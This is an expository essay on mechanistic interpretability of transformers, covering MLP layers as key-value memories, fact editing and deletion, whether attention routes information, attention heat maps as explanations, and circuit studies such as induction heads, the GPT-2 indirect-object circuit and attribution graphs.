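Entries interfere more with each other as edits accumulate. Random keys overlap slightly, so in 4,096 dimensions one simple edit typically disturbs an unrelated fact by about 1.6 per cent of the edit's size. The disturbances from 1,000 such edits partly cancel but still add up to about half the size of one edit. Keys for similar subjects probably overlap more.

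In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of damage in a small transformer built to recall a known set of facts. They scored editing methods on how well they changed the chosen facts without altering others. When 10 per cent of the facts were edited, the scores of the best earlier methods fell to as low as about 30 per cent. Their own method, which replaced the whole MLP layer with one built for the revised set of facts, had a nearly perfect score. But it needs a full list of the facts the layer should store, which nobody has for a large language model.

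They could build such a layer because they had found a formula that gives the weights directly, without training. In their definition, a layer stores a fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the right value than with any wrong one. With their formula, the number of facts a layer can store grows almost in proportion to its number of weights, the best rate any design can achieve. They note that trained language models also store facts at about this rate.

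Storing each fact in its own neuron is much less efficient than spreading every fact over many neurons. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, one neuron's key and value take up 8,192 weights, while choosing one answer out of a million requires only about 20 bits of information. When facts are spread out, the layer's output for one fact includes some interference from all the others, but the answer is still right as long as the correct value scores higher than the alternatives.

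The construction shows that an MLP layer can be a real memory without having separate entries. It does not prove that trained models use the same scheme, but their similar capacity is a reason to doubt that they store each fact in its own neuron or group of four neurons.

### Are the raw entries still worth reading?

A layer that spreads its facts across many neurons may still have individual neurons that people can interpret. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, scored the neurons of five language models on a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders. The neurons did about as well as the autoencoders' features. People who inspected the results by hand also found meaningful concepts almost as easily among the neurons. Specific features absorbed general ones less among the neurons than in the autoencoders.

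The result supports Geva and colleagues, and it weakens the case for training an autoencoder when the model's own neurons can be used without further training. But some of the tests are easy to pass. In one, a classifier has to detect properties such as sentiment from a few features. On Gemma 2 2B, it was right 85 per cent of the time with autoencoder features, 83 per cent with raw neurons, and 80 per cent with the neurons of a transformer whose weights were random.

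Ye and colleagues also tried keeping only the ten most active neurons in a layer. These accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in the layer's output in Gemma 2 2B and 24 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. A person could label all ten and still miss most of what the layer adds.

### Values that push back

In the simple picture, a neuron recognises a subject and its value supplies the answer. Most earlier studies had treated keys and values separately, but Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, compared each neuron's key with its own value. In 83 per cent of cases in their largest models (405 million weights), the value pointed against the direction that activates the neuron. Before training, the figure was about half.

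For example, a neuron with the key (1, 0) and the value (−0.5, 1) responds to the input (2, 0) with a strength of 2 and adds (−1, 2) to the running vector, which becomes (1, 2). The neuron has halved the signal that activated it and added a new one, whereas reading from an ordinary memory leaves the query unchanged.

Oh and colleagues found that most neurons affect the output through neurons in later layers, and only a few, mainly in the last layers, directly make particular words more likely. This may be why Geva and colleagues could not read the lower layers' values as predictions. Many values may be intermediate results that are meaningful only as inputs to later layers.

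Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, studied neurons in Llama 3 models that respond to arithmetic patterns, such as a result that falls within a certain range or leaves a certain remainder. Many of the same neurons were active whether a problem was written in symbols, words or Python code. When the model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one usually corrected the answer, and did so in over 97 per cent of cases for addition and subtraction.

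Naganna and colleagues also describe these neurons with the key-value equation. But if we say that the model has memorised arithmetic rules, "memory" covers both looking up a capital city and working out a sum, so the term does little to distinguish an MLP layer from any other component that turns inputs into outputs.

### Building the lookup table

Researchers at Apple have tried to make MLP layers literally work as key-value memories. In *MemoryLLM*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) object that nobody can list the queries of an ordinary MLP layer, because its input mixes the current token with information from all the earlier ones. In their design, each MLP layer receives only the current token's starting vector, which doesn't depend on the context. The layer therefore has only one possible output for each token in the vocabulary, so engineers can compute all the outputs in advance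 and store them in a table.

Tokens with similar meanings, such as personal names or places, activated similar keys. The MLP layers mattered more for tasks that depend on retrieving knowledge than for those that depend on logical thinking, which fits the idea of a memory. But the models performed worse than conventional ones, so ordinary MLP layers evidently do something useful that a fixed table cannot. Jaiswal and colleagues had to give part of the MLP weights access to context again to close most of the gap.

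### Can a fact be deleted?

MLP layers help to recall facts, but the evidence doesn't support the database metaphor's implications that a model has separate entries, that each has an address, and that an engineer can delete them one at a time. Correcting a fact also works differently. In a database one changes the value, but *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, cites experiments in which updating the keys was generally more effective. It also reviews evidence that attention heads help to store and recall facts, so deleting a fact may require changing more than the MLP layers.

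Dai and colleagues tried to erase four kinds of personal information from a model, and their results show how easily a deletion can look more successful than it is. For each relation, such as place of birth, they set 20 neurons' values to zero and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between. Perplexity for place of birth doubled, from 1,450 to 2,996, but a model with a perplexity of 1,450 was already poor at predicting the answers. For country of citizenship, which the model predicted much better, perplexity rose only from 28 to 38. Erasing work locations had a proportionally larger effect, raising perplexity from 58 to 140, but it also raised perplexity on other relations by 10 per cent.

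Barez and colleagues still discuss knowledge editing and concept erasure as safety applications in their 2026 survey. Developers could use these methods to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before releasing it. A developer who claims to have done so should show that the model also fails on rephrased, reversed and implied questions, and that probes can't recover the information from any layer. Even then, the test covers only the questions and probes that somebody tried. Retraining the model without the relevant texts is more direct but expensive, and the model might still infer the information from other texts.

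A literal lookup table would not solve the problem either. The table in MemoryLLM has an entry for each token, so deleting the one for "Dublin" would affect everything the model says about the city. Individual facts are much easier to delete when they are stored in what Jia and colleagues call explicit memory, a collection of documents outside the model that it searches when needed. Deleting a document removes its information, unless the model also learned it in training.

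## Does attention route information?

An MLP layer processes each token position separately. If it retrieves information about Ireland at the word "Ireland", that information can affect a prediction three words later only if attention heads move it there, since no other component of a standard transformer can. Without attention heads, the model would have to predict each next word from the current word alone.

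Researchers often say that attention routes information, as a computer network routes packets of data between machines. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls moving information the "fundamental action" of an attention head, and to that extent the comparison is literally true. But a computer network delivers each packet unchanged to the address its sender chose, whereas an attention head transforms the information it moves, and the sending position alone doesn't determine where that information goes.

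### Where a head looks and what it carries

Elhage and colleagues split a head into two parts. The query and key weights determine where the head looks, meaning how large a share of attention each position gets. The value and output weights determine what it carries from those positions and how it writes the result into the running vector. The head's output at position i is

A_i1 M x₁ + A_i2 M x₂ + … + A_ii M x_i,

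where each x is the running vector at one position, each A is that position's share of attention, and M is a single matrix that combines the value and output weights.

The toy transformer shows why the two parts need separate study. "Sky" and "train" have the same key, so "is" gives either word 67 per cent of its attention. Their values are opposites, so the model predicts "blue" when the word is "sky" and "late" when it is "train". A plot of the attention shares would look identical for both sentences.

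In small models with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, the split also causes mistakes. A head that attends from "in" and "at" to an earlier "keep" can help complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But what the head carries depends only on "keep", so it makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely after either word, which also favors the wrong phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind.

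### How an induction head repeats a sequence

Two heads in different layers can do something neither could do alone. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Given "red fox ran red", it helps the model predict "fox".

In the first layer, one head attends from each position to the previous token and copies that token's identity into the running vector. The vector at "fox" then contains the identities of both "fox" and the word before it, "red".

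In the second layer, the induction head's query at the final "red" matches any position where the previous word was "red". Suppose a match scores 4 and everything else scores 0.

| Token | What the first head added | Score | Share of attention from the final "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | nothing | 0 | 0.02 |
| fox | the word before was "red" | 4 | 0.95 |
| ran | the word before was "fox" | 0 | 0.02 |
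| red | the word before was "ran" | 0 | 0.02 |

The head carries back the identity of the word it found, "fox", and makes that word more likely to come next.

Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation on random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help with such text, but the induction heads still attended to the right tokens. After publication, the researchers found a software error that had hidden some connections. The mechanism turned out to be slightly more complicated than the example, because two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

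A plot of the induction head's attention would show that "red" attends to "fox" but not why. The explanation involves the head in the first layer, whose plot shows only that each word attends to the one before it.

### Blocking the route

If information reaches a prediction by a particular route, blocking that route should damage the prediction. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* with a method called attention knockout. The method sets the attention score between two positions to minus infinity, so that softmax gives a share of exactly zero. In the toy transformer, stopping "is" from attending to "sky" lowers the probability of "blue" from 68 to 38 per cent.

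The researchers used about 1,200 factual prompts each for GPT-2 and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". Stopping the last position from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35 to 45 per cent and had the largest effect at earlier layers. The models therefore seem to bring the relation ("is owned by") to the last position first, and the subject afterwards.

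Information can also cross between two positions in a neighbouring layer, so the researchers blocked the connection across nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Some information could still have crossed in earlier layers. Blocking one position also increases the attention shares of the others, because the shares must add up to one, so part of the damage may come from this unusual mixture rather than the missing information.

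The roles of attention and MLP layers also differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers to recall at the subject's last token. The simple account in which MLP layers store facts and attention delivers them doesn't fit these models well.

### Relay heads and router heads

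Two studies from 2026 give more direct evidence of routing, because they identify what a few attention heads carry and show that interfering with those heads changes the model's answer.

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. They showed it a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" One group of attention heads finds the right panel when the model processes the word "star". A group of 16 "relay heads" then carries the panel's location to the position where the answer begins, and other heads use the location to read the letter.

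To find out what the relay heads carry, the researchers ran the model on two different images with different questions, and replaced the values the relay heads read in the second run with those from the first. In 87.5 per cent of cases, the second run gave the letter in its own image at the location the first question had asked about. If the heads carried a letter, it should have given the first run's answer. When the researchers stopped the relay heads from attending to the text, the model kept its original answer in only 7.8 per cent of cases, compared with 99.8 per cent when they did the same to randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

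In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a vector for a concept to a model's activations at one of ten positions, without changing the text. They then asked the model which position had changed. Three models averaged between 44 and 66 per cent correct, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. One or two "router heads" in each model helped select the position. When the researchers redirected these heads' attention to a different position, it became the most common answer in all three models, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

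Even here, routing was only part of the process, because a separate set of 32 "gate heads" affected whether the model reported any change. Without their normal contribution, the model often reported no change even though the router heads were supplying a location.

Both experiments used artificial tasks that mainly require finding a location, so they are favourable cases for the routing picture. They show that transformers can learn to route information in nearly the ordinary sense, but they don't show how much of a model's processing of ordinary text works this way.

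### Packets that change on the way

A router in a computer network delivers the same data it received. Geva and colleagues tested whether attention does the same with facts. They used the running vector at the subject to rank the model's roughly 50,000 tokens, and looked at cases where an attention layer later ranked the right answer first. That answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject, so the layer had picked out and strengthened one of many pieces of information about the subject. In 30 per cent of these cases in GPT-2 and 39 per cent in GPT-J, a head's own weights linked the subject to the answer, so these heads seem to store facts as well as move them.

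Heads also blend the information they carry. The toy head averages three values into a single number, which isn't enough to recover the original three. The receiving position's query and the other positions' keys jointly determine how much each position contributes, whereas in a computer network the sender chooses the address.

The information an attention head passes on can matter more than which tokens it attends to. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how models combine the pieces of a split word. Llama 2 7B built nearly the same internal representation for "poor" split into "po" and "or" as for the whole word, but it did not do so for "error" split into "err" and "or". They then copied the output of one early attention layer from successful cases into failed ones that ended in the same piece. This moved the resulting representation 53 per cent of the way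 towards that of the successful word, such as "poor".

Almost all of this effect came from the values at the first piece. Swapping the attention pattern, or the queries and keys behind it, changed very little. The pattern may still matter, because swapping it should do nothing if "or" attends to the previous piece in much the same way in both runs. But someone looking only at the patterns would have missed what distinguished the two cases.

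The heads' output pointed only very slightly towards the vector for the whole word, so the heads didn't move a finished word either. The MLP layer assembled the word by combining their output with the last piece.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, found that models can differ in which part of a head does the routing. They showed models a picture of a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. Answering "red" depended on fewer than 5 per cent of the heads, and deleting these heads made the models give the colour in the picture instead in 68 to 96 per cent of cases. Some heads directly promoted the answer, while others controlled the flow of information. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the controlling heads shifted attention between the image and the text. In PaliGemma, the difference was in the vectors they attended to, which a plot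 of attention shares would not show.

### Attention with nothing to fetch

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one even when no earlier token is useful. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on an attention sink, a token such as the start-of-text marker whose value vector adds almost nothing to the head's output. An induction head, for example, attends to the first token when the current token has not appeared earlier in the text.

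Suppose a head gives 90 per cent of its attention to a start marker with the value 0.01, and 10 per cent to "sky" with the value 3. The marker contributes 0.009 and "sky" contributes 0.3, over 30 times as much, but a plot of the attention shares would make the marker look nine times as important. Elhage and colleagues therefore plot each share multiplied by the length of its value vector.

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral 7B attend as the model reads passages from four novels. Sinks received 60 per cent of the attention, under a broad definition that includes newlines and the first 64 positions of each passage. In the two layers where Oskin tried it, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens did more harm than deleting the head. The sink evidently lets a head have almost no effect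 when it has nothing useful to add.

The remaining attention was mostly local:

| Where the attention went | Share, leaving out sinks |
|---|---|
| The current token | 7% |
| 1 to 64 tokens back | 45% |
| Content words further back | 18% |
| Function words further back, such as "the" | 17% |
| Earlier copies of the current token, or their neighbours | 6% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting and matching quotation marks | 6% |

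Oskin counts the first two rows, about half of the total, as local routing. Attention to the current token moves nothing between positions, so a strict definition of routing would exclude it. The large share for nearby tokens is also weak evidence of their importance. Simple rules that copied what these local heads attended to were almost useless for predicting the next word. A rule based on 16 heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current word predicted the next word better than any rule Oskin built without attention.

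Very few heads specialised in a single operation. Oskin classified 1,005 of the 1,024 as diffuse, and the typical head's main operation accounted for only 23 per cent of its non-sink attention. A label like "relay head" may therefore describe what a head does in one task and leave out most of what it does in others.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, object more generally to the growing catalogue of named heads. They describe each head as a channel that opens for particular directions in the running vectors, which would let researchers compare heads by degree instead of sorting them into types. In their experiments, information passed more strongly between words that fit together, such as a man's name and "he", than between the same name and "she". Their account still treats attention as transmission, but the channel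 is no longer a neutral carrier because the strength of the connection depends on both the message and the receiving word.

### Is a heat map an explanation?

Attention shares are easy to display as a heat map, with darker shading on the words that received larger shares. The word "attention" encourages people to read such a map as a record of what the model considered important. Researchers argued in 2019 about whether this reading was justified, mostly using evidence from recurrent networks with one attention layer near the output.

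Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the prediction was to the word, and how much the prediction changed without it. The average agreement between the attention and sensitivity rankings ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across their tasks, on a scale where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they agree perfectly.

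They also looked for different heat maps that led to the same prediction. In one negative film review, the model's attention fell mainly on "waste". The researchers moved it to "was", and the model still scored the review 0.01, where 0 is negative. They argued that if both maps lead to the same answer, neither can show which word was responsible for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this test had separated attention from the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had searched automatically for new attention shares for each text separately, and no trained model had produced the shares they found. Some of the tasks also barely needed attention. On one set of news articles, a model that gave every word an equal share scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned attention, so changing the attention could hardly have mattered.

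Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded on several tasks, though the attention maps were less extreme. To test whether the new maps were as informative as the originals, they used each set to weight the words in a simpler model that looked at every word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original attention, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative attention. The original attention had evidently picked up something about which words matter, although the alternative did just as well on one medical task.

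The two sides agreed on more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter were convinced by the evidence that attention agrees only weakly with other importance measures, and said their own results should worry anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention. They also distinguished a faithful explanation, which correctly describes how the model reached its answer, from a plausible one, which makes sense to a person. A heat map can be plausible without being faithful. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also took a middle position, concluding that attention "noisily predicts" a word's importance but does not reliably indicate it.

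These results come from older networks, but transformers probably have the same problem. In a recurrent network, the vector at "was" already contains information about nearby words, including "waste", so moving attention between them may change little. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement, between 0.48 and 0.84, in a simpler model that did not mix words before applying attention. Transformers mix words from the first layer. The induction head attends to "fox" only because the vector there also contains information about "red".

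*Order in the Court* (2021) notes that Bastings and Filippova questioned why researchers were using attention to measure importance when other methods already did so directly. Both later worked with Geva on the knockout experiments, which block attention and measure the effect. The choice of metaphor plausibly affected which experiments researchers ran, since thinking of attention as a person's gaze suggests looking at where it falls, while thinking of it as a route suggests blocking it.

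### Highlighted sentences in medicine and law

Researchers have proposed attention as an explanation in fields where people may have to justify decisions. Jain and Wallace included hospital records in their tests, and *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) applied the same approach to models that read doctors' notes. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a case and uses its attention to particular sentences as an explanation. These papers show what researchers offer users, which is weaker evidence than a court or regulator accepting a heat map as a reason.

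The 2025 paper acknowledges the earlier dispute and adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention can provide an explanation without it being the only one. It also checks whether removing the sentences with the most attention changes the predictions. This test is much better than relying on the highlighting alone, but a lawyer challenging a prediction should also ask what happens when sentences that received little attention are removed. If removing one of those changes the prediction just as much, the highlighting has left out something the model relied on. Even if only the highlighted sentences matter, the test doesn't show that the model connected them to the law for a legally valid reason.

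## Do networks contain circuits, and is studying them like biology?

An induction head can continue a repeated sequence only because a head in an earlier layer has copied information about each word to the position after it. Researchers call a combination like this a circuit, and often describe their work as reverse engineering. These terms come from electronics and software, where people design the parts for a purpose and could in principle draw a complete diagram. Many of them also compare their work to biology, where scientists study things nobody designed and may spend a career on one organ. The two comparisons suggest different standards of success, since an account of a quarter of a network would be poor as a wiring diagram but very good by the standards of cell biology.

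### Cells, circuits and compiled programs

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. They studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of its neurons detects cars by combining earlier features that detect windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Other neurons detect curves, and they worked out how the network builds these from simpler curve and line detectors. They then used their explanation to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

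In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complained that the field relied too much on intuition, especially in work on single neurons, and called for hypotheses that evidence could clearly refute. Olah and colleagues thought circuits could meet this standard, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

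Olah and colleagues compared their work to biology from the start, calling it a "cellular biology of deep learning". They modelled their three main claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. The claims were that features are the basic units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Schwann's third claim, that cells form rather as crystals do, was badly wrong, and Olah and colleagues admitted that the evidence for their own third claim was anecdotal. If it is false, they wrote, researchers are like biologists in a world where every species has different organelles, and may have to study a few important models one at a time. When OpenAI announced Microscope, a collection of images of features in nine vision models, it likened the models to the "model organisms" that biologists study. It also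 used an engineering comparison, describing the circuits project as an attempt to reverse engineer networks.

Olah developed the software comparison in detail in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). The weights correspond to a compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the computer's memory, and features to variables. A reverse engineer has to learn what each location in memory represents before the program's instructions make sense. Olah concluded that finding interpretable features is arguably the central task. Some researchers thought finding modules, larger parts that work fairly independently, was more important. Olah replied that a program written as one giant function is hard to understand, but a program without coherent variables would be far worse.

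The case for studying features first rests partly on the comparison. Someone who thought of a network as an organism might have looked for organs first. But researchers also had a practical reason for this choice, because they had already found many neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

The software comparison also has an important weakness, which is that a trained network never had source code. A compiled program usually did, with variables named by a person, so a reverse engineer knows there is something to recover. The two fields also differ in practice. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of notes from a conversation about the two fields, describes a strategy of training a small model to imitate one behaviour, learning what its solution looks like, and scanning the real network for the same pattern. A professional reverse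 engineer who commented on the notes pointed out that much of the work on software is feasible only because tools developed over decades have automated the routine parts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) argue that training resembles evolution, because a simple process produces intricate mechanisms that nobody planned. They also warn against taking the parallel between features and cells too literally, because features, unlike cells, have no settled definition. They still look for circuits and compare their method to drawing a wiring diagram of the brain. The change since 2020 is mostly in emphasis and in how much they expect to explain.

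### How GPT-2 picks the right name

The classic circuit in a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs this task. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The average gap was 3.56 before softmax, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

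A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found heads that together do roughly this:

| Type of head | Where it looks | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | From the second "John" to the first | A signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | From the last word to the second "John" | A signal that steers the name movers away from "John" |
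| Name mover heads | From the last word to "Mary" | A higher score for the name they attend to |

They found these heads by working backwards from the answer with a form of activation patching called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output with its output for a sentence containing three unrelated names. They made this replacement only along routes that led from the head to the part they were studying without passing through other attention heads. If the gap between "Mary" and "John" shrank, the route had carried information the model needed.

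The first round of patching identified three heads, called name movers, that directly raise the score of the right name. The second found four heads that affect where those three attend, and the third found the heads that supply information to those four. At each stage the researchers also tested what the heads do. On average, 59 per cent of the name movers' attention went to the right name. When a calculation made each name mover attend only to a given name, that name was among the head's five top-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

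Induction heads also take part, but here they mainly help signal that "John" is repeated and where it first occurred. Two other heads consistently lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads may make the model's predictions less confident, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

### How much did the circuit explain?

The full circuit has 26 heads, or 18 per cent of the model's total. Wang and colleagues count a head only at the word positions where it matters, so the circuit includes just 1.1 per cent of all combinations of head and position. To test whether the circuit was faithful, meaning that it could do the task about as well as the whole model, they replaced the output of everything else in the attention layers with averages from sentences with unrelated names. The gap between the two names' scores fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87 per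 cent of the original, which made the right name about 22 times as probable as the wrong one instead of 35.

The researchers left the MLP layers in place throughout, so the 87 per cent figure describes 26 heads working with every MLP layer in the model. When they removed all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task, but they did not explain what those layers contribute.

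A faithful circuit can also be incomplete. If a model has two separate circuits for a task and either is enough, a researcher who finds one will reproduce the behaviour perfectly and have no reason to look for the other. Something similar happened in GPT-2 small, where removing all three name movers lowered the gap by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. The researchers added eight of these "backup" heads to the circuit.

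They then tested for completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the removal should affect both equally. Removing random sets of heads, or all heads of one type, produced only small differences. But when the researchers searched automatically for the most damaging sets, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original gap. Most of these sets mixed heads of several types, and the researchers could not say what they had in common.

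A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the two heads that oppose the answer, came within 0.1 of the whole model, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. But the random removals showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, so choosing between the two by how closely they reproduce the model's behaviour would have favoured the worse explanation.

The circuit did support a prediction about new text. If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating the right name should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the part where John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence was about John, the model did so only 0.4 per cent of the time, so the added length did not explain the increase. Wang and colleagues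 acknowledge that somebody could have thought of these sentences without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model processes them.

They also took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up. It too had a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but some of them did not attend to either name. This only weakly supports the claim that similar circuits form in different models. The task remains a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because researchers can compare new findings with the known circuit.

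### From Dallas to Austin

Wang and colleagues explained one behaviour across many sentences, whereas the method behind *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* explains a single answer to a single prompt, using features instead of whole attention heads as its units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

The researchers begin by training a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the outputs of all the model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a "replacement model", whose parts are easier to interpret but which only roughly matches the original. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement chose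 the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of test cases, excluding the easiest ones, in which the original was at least 80 per cent confident.

To study one prompt, the researchers correct the copy by fixing the attention shares at the original model's values and adding an error term wherever the transcoder's output is wrong. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

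With the attention shares fixed, each feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier features, words and error terms. A feature's contribution is its strength multiplied by a connection weight. Suppose "Texas" has a strength of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin"; "say a capital" has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5; and an error term adds 1. The contributions are 3, 2 and 1, so half of the input comes from "Texas" and a sixth is unexplained. An attribution graph shows every contribution as an arrow. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the least influential parts of the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the features, words and error terms while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. They then group similar features by hand.

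For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had paths from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". Since this finding was about the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues checked it in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and led the model to name other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, made it answer "Sacramento". The model evidently used an intermediate step. The graph also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model combined two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

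In another case, Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a line ending in "habit". This surprised the researchers, who had expected the model to write one word at a time and find a rhyme when it reached the end of the line. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

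### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues judge that attribution graphs give them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, though they say this share is hard to quantify. They chose their published cases from the successes, and even in these they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

Some failures follow from the method, which fixes the attention shares, so the graph can't show why the model attended where it did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the reason, which is presumably that "Aunt" came before it. Researchers had explained this kind of behaviour in 2021 with induction heads, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method could be seen as a step backwards here. The graph also didn't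 show how the model identified the right answer to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended.

The checks in the original model are also fairly coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and tried several layers, keeping the one with the largest effect. In a more systematic comparison, the same change to the replacement model and the original had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of arrows are less reliable than single steps.

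Gaining insight into a quarter of the prompts tried may be a respectable start for a young science, and the comparison with biology makes it natural to publish detailed studies of a few specimens. But safety auditing needs more. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss the computation that matters for safety, so an audit that finds nothing should change an auditor's mind only slightly.

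### Several explanations for one behaviour

Suppose a network has to detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. It could check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. Or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either. Both methods give the same output for all four settings of the switches, so we could find out which one the network uses only by looking inside it.

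Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether examining a network's internals can settle which explanation of its behaviour is correct. They trained networks on simple logical tasks and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour and several interpretations of the same circuit. More than one algorithm also passed the standard causal test of matching a network's internal states.

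One reply is that several of these explanations may be true at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a behaviour overdetermined when several pathways could each produce it alone. If a network has two such pathways, finding two circuits is correct, and reporting only one would be a mistake. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel pathways in almost every prompt they studied. But this reply doesn't help when two explanations assign incompatible roles to the same parts. Larger models may make this problem worse because they have many more parts from which to build an explanation, though they also allow a much wider range of tests.

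*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number, so some gave positive results by chance. The paper reports that a simple probe on BERT with random weights could similarly predict, better than chance, whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. A random network still keeps some information about its input words, and a probe can use this even though the network has learned nothing about films.

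The paper proposes running the same analysis on a randomised version of the network and counting only what the trained one has beyond that. This objection is less damaging to the circuit for names than to probes, since a random network would not assign a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John". However, the paper cites work in which causal methods also produced explanations for random networks. For attribution graphs, a good control would be to build one for a randomised model and ask people who don't know its origin whether they can find a convincing story in it.

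### Is a small circuit found or assumed?

Circuit research looks for a small part of a network that is responsible for a behaviour, and its methods make finding one likely. Wang and colleagues followed the attention heads with the largest effects. Transcoders are trained with a penalty for using many features, and researchers then prune the resulting graph. A computation spread thinly over the whole network would be hard to find this way, and might look like a small circuit with a large error term.

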